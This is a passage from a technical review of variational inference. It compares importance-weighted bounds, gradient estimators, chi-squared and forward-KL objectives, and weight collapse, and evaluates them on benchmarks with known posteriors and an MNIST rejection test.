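| MIWAE | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 | −85.60 | −84.56 |
| PIWAE | 4 of 16 | 1 of 64 | −85.68 | −84.40 |

The IWAE trains directly on the 64-draw bound, yet MIWAE and PIWAE both reach higher values of that bound. The three hardly differ in log p(x), so the gain comes mainly from the encoder. The regrouping needs no extra draws, but it gives the encoder a smaller K, which moves the encoder's target from the chi-squared divergence back towards the reverse KL. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that a weighted set is worth, was much larger for the VAE and MIWAE than for the IWAE and PIWAE. The VAE's model may have had posteriors that are easier to approximate, but training on a tighter bound still did not produce an encoder better suited to reweighting.

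A second remedy changes the gradient formula. The encoder affects log w in two ways, by moving the draws and by changing the density q at a given draw. The second effect adds a noisy term that mostly averages out. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) rewrites this term so that the whole gradient passes through the draws:

    Σₖ w̃ₖ² ∇ log w(zₖ),   differentiating only through zₖ

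When the weights are even, each w̃ₖ is about 1/K, and the sum of K terms has a mean of order 1/K and a standard deviation of order 1/K^1.5. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises as √K instead of falling. The estimate is exactly zero when q equals the posterior, because log w is then constant. The formula needs no extra samples, but it works only for latent variables that can be reparameterised, which excludes class labels.

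Two methods from the previous section also prevent the signal from fading. With α strictly between 0 and 1, the VR-IWAE bound of Daudel and colleagues still depends on the encoder when K is infinite, but it is looser. The method of Jiang and colleagues keeps the tighter bound but works only for normal approximations.

### Gradients for discrete variables

For class labels and other discrete variables, an alternative is the score-function gradient, which raises or lowers log q at each draw according to how much that draw contributed to the bound. A widely used version called VIMCO calculates the contribution of draw i as

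    log( mean of all K weights ) − log( the same mean with wᵢ replaced by a substitute )

where the substitute is the average of the other weights. Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of this estimator also vanishes as K grows, and traced the failure to the substitute.

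The reason is visible when the weights are small and even. The full gradient also contains the term −Σᵢ w̃ᵢ ∇ log q(zᵢ). The contribution of draw i is about w̃ᵢ − 1/K, so the w̃ᵢ parts cancel and leave −(1/K) Σᵢ ∇ log q(zᵢ). This sum has mean zero and noise of order 1/√K, which is much larger than the signal of order 1/K. If the substitute is zero, the contribution is −log(1 − w̃ᵢ), or about w̃ᵢ + w̃ᵢ²/2. The cancellation then leaves ½ Σᵢ w̃ᵢ² ∇ log q(zᵢ), which has the same squared weights as the doubly reparameterised formula.

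Earlier researchers had proposed the estimator with a zero substitute without a guarantee on its signal-to-noise ratio. Daudel, Tran and Zhang prove that this ratio grows as √K. However, the estimator's noise does not disappear when q equals the posterior, and when a few weights dominate, the growth may start only at an impractically large K. The three researchers designed new substitutes that remove the first problem and can be combined with a positive α to reduce the second. Their experiments on models with discrete hidden variables and on time-series models supported the theory.

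### Weight collapse in many dimensions

These remedies work well only if the weights are reasonably even, which is harder to achieve with more hidden variables. If p and q both treat the variables as independent, log w is a sum with one term per variable, so small mismatches add up. In the earlier example from Daudel and colleagues, p and q are normal distributions whose centres differ by 1 in each of d coordinates, so log(p/q) has mean −d/2 and variance d. With 100 variables, its standard deviation is 10, and the heaviest of 1,000 weights is typically about seven times the next heaviest. The importance-weighted bound is then about 24 nats below log p(x), and the ELBO is 50 nats below. The average of (p/q)² is e^d, so approximating the gap as χ²/(2K) is accurate only with more than 10⁴³ draws.

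Daudel and colleagues conclude that the importance-weighted and VR-IWAE bounds are of limited interest when the number of draws grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. Under a second set of assumptions, they reach the same conclusion when the number of draws grows more slowly than exponentially with the cube root of the number of variables.

*Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (Geffner and Domke, 2021) measured how this affects the fitted approximation. It tested five estimators, including the wake update and the doubly reparameterised gradient. Four divide each weight by the sum of the weights, and the fifth divides each by the largest weight. The target was a normal distribution with independent variables whose variances ranged from 0.2 to 10, and q had one variance v for all of them. For 1,000 variables, the best v is about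 2.5 under the reverse KL, 5.1 under the forward KL and 6.3 under the chi-squared divergence. Training started at v = 9, above all three.

With 10 variables and at least 100 draws, one of the forward-KL estimators recovered the correct variance almost exactly. With 100 or 1,000 variables, the results moved towards the reverse-KL answer even with 1,000 draws per step, and the two largest weights made up almost all of the total weight. The same happened in Bayesian logistic regression. With 61 variables, 100 draws were enough for a near-optimal fit, but with 120 variables, 1,000 draws barely improved the variances. The means were correct throughout, so the error was almost entirely overconfidence. Geffner and Domke know of no theoretical explanation for the drift towards the reverse KL, and regard it as a reasonable way for a method to fail. It is milder than the point-like collapse on the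 two moons, possibly because the targets here have a single peak.

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias, so one might prefer an unbiased gradient. Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, show that this makes matters worse. Their α is the order in the earlier Rényi formula, with the reverse KL at 0, the forward KL at 1 and the chi-squared divergence at 2. For normal distributions with independent variables and the same centre, each variable multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

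    f(λ, α) = 1 / √( 1 + α²(λ − 1)² / (1 + 2α(λ − 1)) )

where λ is the variance of q divided by that of p, and the ratio is now the squared average gradient divided by the average squared gradient. The factor is 1 for the reverse KL. For any other α it is below 1 unless λ is 1, so the signal declines exponentially with the number of variables.

In their example, p has 128 variables and q has twice its standard deviation in each one. At α = 0.4, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and matching the reverse KL's ratio of one third would take about four billion draws per step. In simulations with these distributions, training on the reverse KL converged in about 30 steps, while the other objectives made almost no progress in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 draws each. The variance of the gradient was sometimes tiny, but the gradient was even smaller. Neither switching to the Adam optimiser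 nor starting with a wide q helped. In logistic regression, training became difficult at only 14 variables, where α = 0.3 needed at least 1,000 draws per step.

Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, connect these failures to the Pareto k diagnostic. When the weights have a heavy tail, rare, huge values make up most of their average, so an estimate from a limited sample is usually too low even if it is unbiased. In their simulation with k above 0.7, the average of a million draws was still far below the true mean. The chi-squared divergence squares the weights, which doubles the tail index, so by their rule its estimates become unreliable when k exceeds 0.35, compared with 0.7 for the forward KL.

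They fitted independent normal distributions to normal targets in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.5. As the number of variables rose from 1 to 50, k grew rapidly for the forward-KL fit and stayed fairly stable for the reverse-KL fit. The wider forward-KL fit gave worse weights because, although it covers the target's region, its draws rarely land there in high dimensions. With 50 variables, the target has a variance of 0.5 in 49 of its 50 principal directions, while the forward-KL fit has a variance of 1 in all of them. Only about one draw in 700 from that fit is as close to the centre, across those 49 directions, as a typical draw from the target.

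Dhaka and colleagues therefore recommend heavy-tailed approximations and mass-covering divergences only for posteriors with few variables. For larger problems they advise keeping the reverse KL and either using a more flexible q or rewriting the model so that its posterior is easier to fit. Their advice concerns single posteriors, not encoders, but it addresses the cause of the difficulty, since the importance weights are equal in any number of dimensions if q matches p. A flexible q is harder to optimise, and it can still lose a peak, as the normalising flows in the annealing experiments did.

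### Infinite and misleading chi-squared estimates

The chi-squared objective can fail even with one variable, because the divergence between normal distributions is infinite when q is too narrow. The condition for a usable gradient is stricter than the condition for a finite divergence. Geffner and Domke show that the unbiased gradient has finite variance only if

    α × (variance of q) > (α − ½) × (variance of p)

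The chi-squared divergence is finite when the variance of q is more than half that of p, but its gradient estimate has finite variance only when the variance of q is more than three quarters that of p.

With several variables, the condition has to hold in every direction, and correlation makes that harder. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.8, the posterior has a variance of 1.8 along its long axis. For an independent q, the chi-squared divergence is finite only when q's variance is above 0.9, and its gradient has finite variance only when q's variance is above 1.35. The optimum is 1.37, so training that approaches it from below has to cross a range where the gradient has infinite variance. The reverse-KL fit has a variance of 0.36, where the objective itself is infinite.

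Sample estimates of an infinite divergence are still finite, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose p is N(0, 1), q is N(0, 0.1²) and log p(x) is 0. The exact χ upper bound (CUBO) of Dieng and colleagues is infinite, but an estimate from 100 draws of q falls below 0 in about three runs out of four. This happens because the draws that would make the estimate large almost never occur. A practitioner who trusted the estimate would mistake it for a tight upper bound.

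In *Challenges in Computing and Optimizing Upper Bounds of Marginal Likelihood*, Pradier, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2018) trained a normal q with one free parameter on a N(0, 1) target, so an exact fit was possible. They started q with its mean 1, 2, 4 or 10 units from the target's, or with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10. Training on the reverse KL succeeded from all eight starting points. Training on the CUBO failed from five of them with 100 draws per step and from three with a million. The starting points explain much of the difficulty. The chi-squared divergence is infinite for the two smallest standard deviations, about nine million when the mean is 4 units away, and about 10⁴³ when it is 10 units away. In several cases the estimated upper bound was below the true value even with a million draws. The version of the objective with unbiased gradients did no better.

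They found the same bias in a model that infers the topics of a document. For a one-word document, log p(x) was exactly −1.10. Using a q trained on the ELBO, the median CUBO estimate was −0.89 with 100 draws and −0.31 with 100,000. The estimate rose because larger samples included more of the rare, large weights. A narrow spread among repeated estimates from small samples is therefore no evidence that the bound is accurate.

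Pradier and colleagues recommend a warm start, using either the most probable value of the hidden variables or a short period of reverse-KL training. In the topic model, training on a 100-word document diverged with a random start but worked with a warm one. A warm start adds little computation and helps most when the centre of q is far from the posterior. For correlated variables, it also has to widen q, because the chi-squared divergence can be infinite at the reverse-KL fit. They also suggest checking the bound with draws from the prior. This check does not depend on the encoder's draws, but it becomes inefficient when the posterior occupies a small part of the prior.

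The χ-VAE uses a heavy-tailed t distribution to avoid the infinite values. If the posterior is normal, the ratio p/q then has an upper limit, so the objective and its gradient noise are both finite. The limit can still be enormous when there are many hidden variables, and Dhaka and colleagues warn that the estimates remain unreliable in that case.

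## Tests on problems where the right posterior is known

Researchers can measure the error of an approximate posterior directly only by comparing it with the exact one. In a linear model with normal noise, a formula gives the exact posterior. When there are only a few discrete possibilities, a computer can list them all. In other cases, researchers use long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) in place of the exact answer, as in the galaxy test of SMC-Wake, though a chain may miss a peak.

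Tests with a known posterior separate the encoder's error from the model's, but they can't show how a method behaves on real data that the model fits poorly. The problems also tend to be small, which favors methods that depend on importance weights.

### A linear model with a known posterior

Lopez and colleagues compared four methods on probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA). In this model, x is a normally distributed hidden vector z multiplied by a matrix, plus independent normal noise. The posterior is normal and its variables are generally correlated, but the encoder treats them as independent, so no method could match the posterior exactly. The researchers simulated 1,000 data points and trained on 800. They held the matrix fixed and let each method learn the noise variances together with its encoder. Each method then used importance sampling to estimate the probability that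 the first hidden variable exceeds a threshold.

Their theory suggests that an encoder for this purpose should be too wide rather than too narrow. It rests on a measure of mismatch, written ‖A‖:

    ‖A‖ = largest value, over all directions, of | posterior variance / encoder variance − 1 |

An encoder with half the posterior's variance has a mismatch of 1, and one with a quarter has a mismatch of 3. Doubling the variance gives 0.5 and quadrupling it gives 0.75, and the mismatch stays below 1 however wide the encoder is. Under the paper's bound on importance-sampling error, extra draws help less when the mismatch is larger. The bound is very loose. Halving it takes about 65,000 times as many draws when the encoder has twice the posterior's variance, and about four billion times as many when it has half. The bound therefore suggests that an encoder that is too wide is safer than one that is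 too narrow, but it doesn't show how many draws to use.

The main experiment used 5 draws per data point in training, and a second run used 200. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated probability, the exact log p(x) on held-out data (higher is better) and the Pareto k diagnostic, averaged over five random initialisations.

| Method | Error, 5 draws | Error, 200 draws | log p(x), 5 draws | log p(x), 200 draws | Pareto k, 5 draws | Pareto k, 200 draws |
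|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.103 | 0.062 | −17.65 | −17.22 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| IWAE | 0.032 | 0.028 | −16.91 | −16.93 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Wake-wake | 0.043 | 0.021 | −16.93 | −16.92 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| χ-VAE | 0.030 | 0.073 | −16.92 | −17.28 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

With 5 draws, the χ-VAE had the lowest error, and the VAE's was more than three times as high. With 200 draws, wake-wake had the lowest error and the χ-VAE had the highest, above even the VAE's. Only the IWAE did well in both runs.

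The mode-covering methods did not produce wide encoders with 5 draws. The mismatch was 1.69 for the VAE, 1.30 for the IWAE, 2.32 for wake-wake and 1.13 for the χ-VAE. A value above 1 means that the encoder has less than half the posterior's variance in some direction, which also makes the chi-squared divergence infinite. In its worst direction, the wake-wake encoder had less than a third of the right variance and was narrower than the VAE's encoder. An exact forward-KL fit with independent variables can also be too narrow in some directions, but its mismatch is smaller than the reverse KL's in Lopez and colleagues' calculation for two variables.

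Lopez and colleagues do not explain why the χ-VAE declined. With 200 draws its mismatch was 1.00, which would normally go with a k of at most 0.5, but its k was 0.98. An extremely wide encoder would fit both numbers, since its mismatch approaches 1 and few of its draws land where the posterior is high. An encoder with a misplaced centre would also fit them, since ‖A‖ does not depend on the centre.

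Part of the VAE's error came from training. Extra draws reduced the error from 0.103 to 0.062, even though they leave the objective unchanged and only make the gradient of the ELBO less noisy. With 5 draws, repeatedly raising and lowering the weight of the divergence from the prior reduced the error to 0.050, and giving the encoder extra updates reduced it to 0.057. The IWAE's error was still lower, at 0.032, so the objective probably matters too, but comparing the IWAE with an ordinary VAE exaggerates the objective's effect.

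The VAE's decoder also adapted to its encoder, learning a model whose posterior was easier for the encoder to approximate but losing about 0.7 nats of log p(x) per data point. The encoder had an acceptable k of 0.54 on the VAE's own model. When the researchers froze the models that the other three methods had learned and fitted new encoders to them with the reverse KL, k rose above 0.7. The three-step procedure, which freezes the best model and combines several encoders, had the lowest error in both runs. It started from the IWAE's model in the run with 5 draws and from the wake-wake model in the run with 200.

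### When a wide encoder biases the model

A wide encoder helps importance sampling but distorts the choice of decoder, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose there is one hidden variable, the model's posterior has variance s, and the encoder has the right centre and variance d. The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is

    ½ ( d/s + log s ) + a term that does not depend on s

The gap is smallest when the model's posterior variance s equals the encoder's variance d, so training pulls the model towards a posterior as wide as the encoder. If the right posterior variance is 1, the slope of the gap at s = 1 is (1 − d)/2. An encoder with twice the right variance therefore pulls the model towards a wider posterior with a strength of 0.5, and one with half the right variance pulls it towards a narrower posterior with a strength of 0.25. The pull grows without limit as the encoder gets wider,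 but it never exceeds 0.5 when the encoder is too narrow.

Lopez and colleagues checked this on a two-variable PCA model in which only one parameter, λ, was unknown. They fitted each encoder at λ = 0, froze it, and plotted the five-draw bound for other values of λ. The bounds that used the wake-wake and χ-VAE encoders varied more sharply with λ and peaked further from its true value, 0.82, than those that used the VAE and IWAE encoders.

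This test uses frozen encoders fitted to the wrong model, whereas real training keeps updating them. In the larger experiment, the bias did no visible harm with 5 draws, since the IWAE, wake-wake and the χ-VAE were within 0.02 of each other in log p(x). The bias also doesn't readily explain why the χ-VAE learned a worse model with 200 draws, because extra draws tighten the bound and should weaken the bias.

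### Several peaks and discrete unknowns

The PCA posterior has one peak, so that experiment cannot test mode collapse. Li and colleagues used a toy model with a one-dimensional latent variable, drawn from a mixture of four normal distributions, that determines the probability of a yes-or-no observation. When the observation is "no", the true posterior has large peaks near −8 and −2 and a small one near 1. The encoder could output only a single normal distribution for each observation.

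They trained the encoder on the logarithm of the chi-squared objective and the model on the importance-weighted bound. Over ten runs, this combination gave a higher held-out likelihood than ordinary ELBO training and recovered the model's parameters more accurately. The encoder also gave higher probability to the true hidden values, which is a direct sign of better coverage. The combination outperformed the upper-bound method of Dieng and colleagues on the same measures. The conditions were favourable, with 5,000 draws per step for a single hidden variable.

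Variable selection, the problem of deciding which of many candidate predictors belong in a regression, is a harder test. Suppose two predictors carry nearly the same information, so that the exact posterior gives 50% to a model with only the first and 50% to a model with only the second. Each predictor then has an inclusion probability of 50%. As with the two diagonal peaks earlier, the best independent approximation under the reverse KL covers only one of the two models, so its inclusion probabilities are 100% and 0%. Under the forward KL, both are 50%, which is right, but half of the approximation's draws include both predictors or neither.

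Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, kept an independent approximation of this kind and changed only the objective. They used the VR-IWAE bound, which has a setting α that runs from the ELBO at 1 to the importance-weighted bound at 0. They integrated out the regression coefficients and noise variance exactly, which left only the yes-or-no decisions to approximate. With N draws, they prove that the largest error in any inclusion probability satisfies

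    largest error ≤ C √( α + 1/(Nα) )

for some constant C. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the error therefore falls at least as fast as N^(−1/4), even if the decisions are strongly dependent. At that guaranteed rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many draws. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible approximation, and it covers the individual inclusion probabilities but not combinations of them.

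One of their data sets, which has the body fat of 251 men and 13 candidate predictors, allows an exact check because a computer can list all 8,192 possible models. In 50 runs, all four importance-weighted variants gave more accurate inclusion probabilities than the ELBO on average, and the gain was largest when α started near 1 and fell during training. With that schedule, 48% to 56% of runs had a Pareto k of 0.7 or less, compared with 24% for the ELBO. With a fixed α the share was 16% to 18%, even though the inclusion probabilities were still more accurate than the ELBO's. An approximation can get each inclusion probability nearly right and still be a poor basis for reweighting, because it misses the dependence between the choices of which predictors to include.

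Mai and colleagues also simulated data with 1,000 predictors and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring ones. They used 100,000 steps of Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC, as the reference. Training with the ELBO gave many inclusion probabilities near 0 or 1 where the reference did not strongly favour including or excluding the predictor, which is the overconfidence expected from the two-predictor example. The importance-weighted variants were much closer to the reference. Reweighting made the ELBO results worse, and only 16% of the ELBO runs had an acceptable k.

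With 5,000 predictors they had no reliable reference, so they measured how well each method recovered the 20 relevant predictors. The importance-weighted variants scored about 0.10 higher on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false predictors. They trained in 41 to 87 seconds, against 175 for the ELBO, with the same 300 draws per step. The small number of relevant predictors probably helped, since the weights vary mainly with the predictors whose inclusion is uncertain. On a real data set with 71 observations and 4,088 genes, at most 8 of 50 runs had an acceptable k.

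### Inverse problems with stretched posteriors

Solving an inverse problem means inferring physical quantities from noisy measurements. The measurements may tightly constrain some combinations of those quantities and barely constrain others, which makes the posterior long and thin. The posterior's condition number is its largest variance in any direction divided by its smallest. Srivastava, Hazra and Dubbaku (2026), in *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems*, compared three objectives on problems with condition numbers from about 9 to more than 10,000.

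All three used a fixed decoder that imitates the physics, and an encoder that outputs a normal distribution with correlations. The objectives were as follows:

- The reverse-KL version is the usual reconstruction term plus β times the divergence of the encoder from the prior.
- The Jensen–Shannon version adds a forward-KL term, the average of −log q at the true parameters of each training example.
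- The Wasserstein version keeps the forward-KL term but replaces the divergence from the prior with the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The next table gives the Wasserstein distance between the encoder's posterior and the reference, so lower is better. For the linear problems, the reference is the exact posterior, and each figure is an average over test observations. For the heat problems, the reference is MCMC, and each figure comes from one representative test case.

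| Problem | Unknowns | Condition number | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, well-conditioned | 5 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Heat in a rod | 2 | 56 | 0.0021 | 0.0036 | 0.0044 |
| Heat in a plate | 9 | 1,900 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Linear, ill-conditioned | 5 | 8,000 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
| Heat in a plate, conductivity varying with temperature | 4 | 11,500 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

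The reverse KL was slightly better on the two well-conditioned problems and clearly worse on the other three. On the last problem, most of the gain over the whole test set came from adding the forward-KL term. The Wasserstein version's median distance was 0.164 lower than the reverse-KL version's, but only 0.004 lower than the Jensen–Shannon version's.

These results do not show that the reverse KL causes overconfidence on stretched posteriors. In the ill-conditioned linear problem, the reverse-KL variances were 16% to 22% too large in all five directions, while those of the Wasserstein version were 3% to 22% too small. The Wasserstein version was therefore overconfident, even though it had the lowest error. Its error was low because its variance was only 3% off in the least certain direction, which holds 87% of the total variance.

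The reverse-KL error in that problem can be traced to the weight β. In Srivastava and colleagues' analysis, the reverse-KL version gives a variance of β/(λ + β) in a direction where the data supply information λ. The exact variance is 1/(λ + 1), so the standard ELBO, with β = 1, is correct in every direction. The five fitted variances all match the formula with β = 1.2 to within 2%, and those in the well-conditioned problem match it with β = 1 to within about 3%. Srivastava and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each method against a reference posterior, so the variance errors reflect the tuning and not the direction of the KL divergence.

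In the ill-conditioned linear problem, errors in the variances account for less than a tenth of the reverse KL's squared distance, and misplaced means account for nearly all the rest. The other two objectives were trained on the true parameter values, which show directly where the mean should be, but the reverse KL was not. An ordinary VAE could not use such values either, because nobody knows the true hidden variables behind a real image.

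In the two plate problems, the reverse-KL covariance had errors of 108% and 177% in the representative cases. An encoder that is too narrow in every direction can have an error of at most 100%, which it reaches when its covariance shrinks to zero, so this encoder must have been too wide in at least some directions.

### Forward KL on simulated examples

Forward-KL training needs no importance weights if the model generates the training examples, as in the sleep phase of reweighted wake-sleep. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with reverse-KL training for networks that read a whole data set and output a distribution over a model's parameters.

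When the exact posterior was a two-dimensional normal distribution, training with either the forward or the reverse KL divergence gave a very close approximation. For harder models, the table gives the squared Wasserstein distance between samples from the transformer networks and MCMC samples, with the distance for the prior as a baseline. The networks output either a normal distribution with independent variables or a normalizing flow, which can have several peaks.

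| Problem | Output distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of two clusters, 5 dimensions | Normal | 2.40 | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Centres of two clusters, 5 dimensions | Flow | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.01 |
| Linear regression, 100 inputs | Normal | 5.83 | 4.84 | 13.53 |
| Linear classification, 100 inputs | Normal | 14.70 | 12.84 | 16.72 |
| Neural-network regression, 25 inputs | Normal | 36.32 | 35.86 | 36.46 |

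The posterior in the cluster problem has two mirror-image peaks, like those in the two-group models that Sheng and colleagues tested. Switching from a normal distribution to a flow halved the distance to the true posterior under the forward KL but left it unchanged under the reverse KL. In plots of the samples, the forward KL covers both labellings and the reverse KL covers only one. The more flexible encoder therefore did not prevent collapse under the reverse KL.

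For models with more parameters, the reverse KL came somewhat closer to the MCMC samples than the forward KL did. The forward-KL networks used no importance weights, so bad weights can't explain the difference. On the neural-network regression, neither the reverse nor the forward KL came much closer to the MCMC samples than the prior did. The posterior of such a model has many equivalent peaks, and the MCMC chains may not have visited them all. Mittal and colleagues call the comparison with MCMC a crude proxy for quality.

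The objectives ranked differently on prediction than on posterior accuracy. On the cluster problem with a normal output, the average squared distance from a data point to the nearest predicted centre was 0.49 for the reverse KL and 2.50 for the forward KL. This agrees with Dieng and colleagues' remark about predictions from a single peak. Choosing one labelling doesn't make the predictions worse, but stretching a single bell curve over both labellings puts the centres in the wrong place.

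The same researchers tested what happens when the assumed model is wrong. They trained networks for a neural-network regression, then gave them data from a different random process. The prediction error was 14.7 for the forward KL and 0.16 for the reverse KL. Training the reverse-KL network on data from that process reduced its error to 0.07. Forward-KL training could not use these data because it needs the true parameters, which are known only for simulated data. But much of the forward KL's error was not caused by the wrong model, since it had also predicted poorly on this type of model when the assumptions were right.

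### Coverage tests

The forward KL avoids some causes of overconfidence, but it does not guarantee calibration. When scientists in astronomy, particle physics and neuroscience have a simulator but no formula for the likelihood, they use neural posterior estimation, which trains on simulated examples with the forward KL. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) notes that earlier work found neural methods of this kind overconfident.

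A coverage test detects overconfidence without an exact posterior. Like the simulation check of Yao and colleagues, it uses parameters drawn from the prior and data simulated from them. It measures how often the smallest region holding, say, 80% of the network's posterior probability contains the true parameters.

A coverage plot shows this share for every level from 0 to 100%. A calibrated network follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

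Forward-KL training can fail the test by overfitting. Suppose the true parameter is a weighted sum of 50 measurements plus normal noise, and the network learns the 50 weights and the size of the noise from 100 simulated examples. The network fits some of the noise, so its predicted variance is on average half the true noise variance, while its errors on new data have about twice the true noise variance. A nominal 95% interval then contains the right value only about 67% of the time. With 10,000 examples, coverage rises to about 95%. The exact optimum of the forward KL is calibrated, but 100 examples are too few to find it.

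Passing a coverage test is weak evidence on its own. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage, because the true parameters are drawn from the prior. A network can also be too confident for some data and too cautious for others, and these errors can cancel in the average. Coverage should therefore be reported alongside a measure of how much the network has learned from the data, such as the average of log q at the true parameters.

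Like other checks on simulated data, the test cannot detect a simulator that is wrong about the real world. O'Callaghan and colleagues address this problem by adding an error model between the simulator's output and the real observations. They fit it on real data without known parameters, using an importance-weighted objective that groups draws separately for the encoder, as Rainforth and colleagues proposed. They report better calibration on benchmarks with deliberately wrong simulators, but note that fitting the best error model in a chosen family does not guarantee coverage. The correction works only if that family can describe how the simulator is wrong.

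## Digit classification with a class that has no labels

The exact posterior for images of real handwriting is unknown, so an approximation has to be judged by the decisions it leads to. Lopez and colleagues did this on MNIST with a classifier that could decline to answer. They knew of no earlier test of a semi-supervised generative model on such decisions.

### The rejection test

The experiment used half of the 70,000 images for training and half for testing. In the training half, 1,500 images of the digits 0 to 8 kept their labels. The other training images, including all the nines, had none. The M1+M2 model had classes only for the digits 0 to 8, so the right decision for a nine was to reject it.

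When to reject an image depends on how much worse it is to misclassify it. If misclassifying is ten times as bad as rejecting, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to reject whenever the largest class probability is below 90%. This rule needs accurate probabilities as well as the right most probable class, because a classifier that gives 99% to one class for every image never rejects any.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of rejected images that are nines, and recall is the share of nines that the rule rejects. The area averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold varies. A random ordering would score about 0.10, because about one image in ten is a nine, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

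The next table gives this area, with the importance-weighted bound on held-out images (higher is better).

| Method | Held-out bound | Pareto k | Area for rejecting nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | −104.74 | about 1 or more | 0.35 |
| IWAE | −101.92 | about 1 or more | 0.45 |
| Wake-wake | −102.82 | about 1 or more | 0.29 |
| χ-VAE | −105.29 | about 1 or more | 0.44 |

All four methods beat chance, but none was good at finding nines. If precision were 0.45 at every threshold, rejecting half of the roughly 3,500 nines in the test set would also reject about 2,100 other digits, and at a precision of 0.35 it would reject about 3,200. The scores are averages with no reported spread between runs, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.44 means little.

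Wake-wake had the lowest score, although its target, the forward KL, is mode-covering. The wake update may have performed poorly because it learns from the encoder's own draws. The Pareto k values fit this explanation, since importance weights with such heavy tails give one or two of the 30 training draws most of the influence.

### Separating the encoder from the decoder

The rows of the table differ in decoder as well as encoder, so the differences in results cannot be attributed to the encoder's objective alone. Lopez and colleagues therefore also froze each decoder and fitted new encoders to it. They report that the χ-VAE encoder, or a combination of encoders, led to better decisions. The best result came from their three-step procedure, which started from the IWAE's model because that model had the highest bound. The procedure outperformed every encoder used alone, so its area was above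 0.45, and it also had the best accuracy.

This comparison is better evidence for the chi-squared objective than the table, but the χ-VAE also used a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution for its encoder, while the others used a normal one. A wider spread of codes can lower the classifier's confidence even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose q(c|z) switches abruptly from "7" to "4" at z = 0, and the encoder's distribution for some image is centred at 1. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation 0.5, 2.3% of the codes fall on the "7" side. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the share is 16%. For a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, it is 5%.

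It is also unclear how much of the combination's gain came from importance weighting. The reported results are plug-in estimates, which the paper defines only for a single encoder. If the combined estimate averaged the encoders' class probabilities, it was an ensemble, which is less confident wherever its members disagree. For example, if one encoder gives an image of a nine a 99% probability of being a 4 and another gives it a 99% probability of being a 7, the average is about 50% for each, and the image is rejected. The experiment did not include an ensemble of several ordinary VAEs, which would have shown whether the mixture of objectives mattered.

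### Why importance sampling did badly

For the labelled digits, the plug-in estimate was right for 95% to 97% of images under all four methods. Self-normalised importance sampling, which should correct the encoder's errors, was right for only about 60%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Pareto k values may explain this. Under Vehtari and colleagues' rule of thumb, the number of draws needed grows without limit as k approaches 1. Lopez and colleagues used 200 draws.

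Their estimator has another weakness. For each class c it works as follows:

1. Draw a code z from q(z|x) and a style vector u from q(u|z,c).
2. Average p(x,z,c,u) / ( q(z|x) q(u|z,c) ) over the draws, which estimates p(x,c).
3. Divide the result by the sum of the estimates for all nine classes.

These steps do not use the classifier q(c|z), which learned directly from the labels through the classification loss. Lopez and colleagues therefore expected the estimator to be less accurate than the plug-in estimate.

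Errors in the nine estimates can then outweigh real differences between classes. Suppose log p(x,c) is 3 nats higher for the correct class than for its closest rival, which would give the correct class a probability of 95% if those were the only two classes. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the rival gets the higher estimate in 24% of cases. A third possibility is that the decoder never learned to separate the classes well, as in the functional collapse that Yacoby and colleagues described. In that case even the exact posterior would classify badly. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the 60% figure.

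The failure weakens the link between the experiment and its theory. Wide encoders are supposed to help because they make good proposals for importance sampling, but the reported scores come from using the encoders directly. The high k values also cast doubt on the ranking of the four models, because with weights this uneven, even 10,000 draws may leave a held-out bound well below log p(x).

### Ranking is not calibration

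The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how a method ranks the images. A classifier that is 99.0% confident on every nine and 99.9% confident on every other digit would score a perfect 1, despite being badly overconfident about the nines. One that reports 96% confidence for every image and is right for 96% of the digits 0 to 8 would be calibrated on those digits but would score about 0.10. Lopez and colleagues interpret the VAE's low score as overconfidence. They may be right, but they did not measure calibration error.

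Using nines as the test class makes the score harder to interpret. The class probabilities must sum to 100% over the digits 0 to 8, whatever the image shows, so even an exact posterior can be nearly certain about an image that fits no class. Suppose each class is a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 20 dimensions, so a typical member lies at a squared distance of 20 from its centre. A nine with squared distances of 50 from the "4" centre and 60 from the "7" centre would be very unusual for either class. But the log-densities differ by 5 nats, so with equal prior probabilities the exact posterior gives "4" more than 99%.

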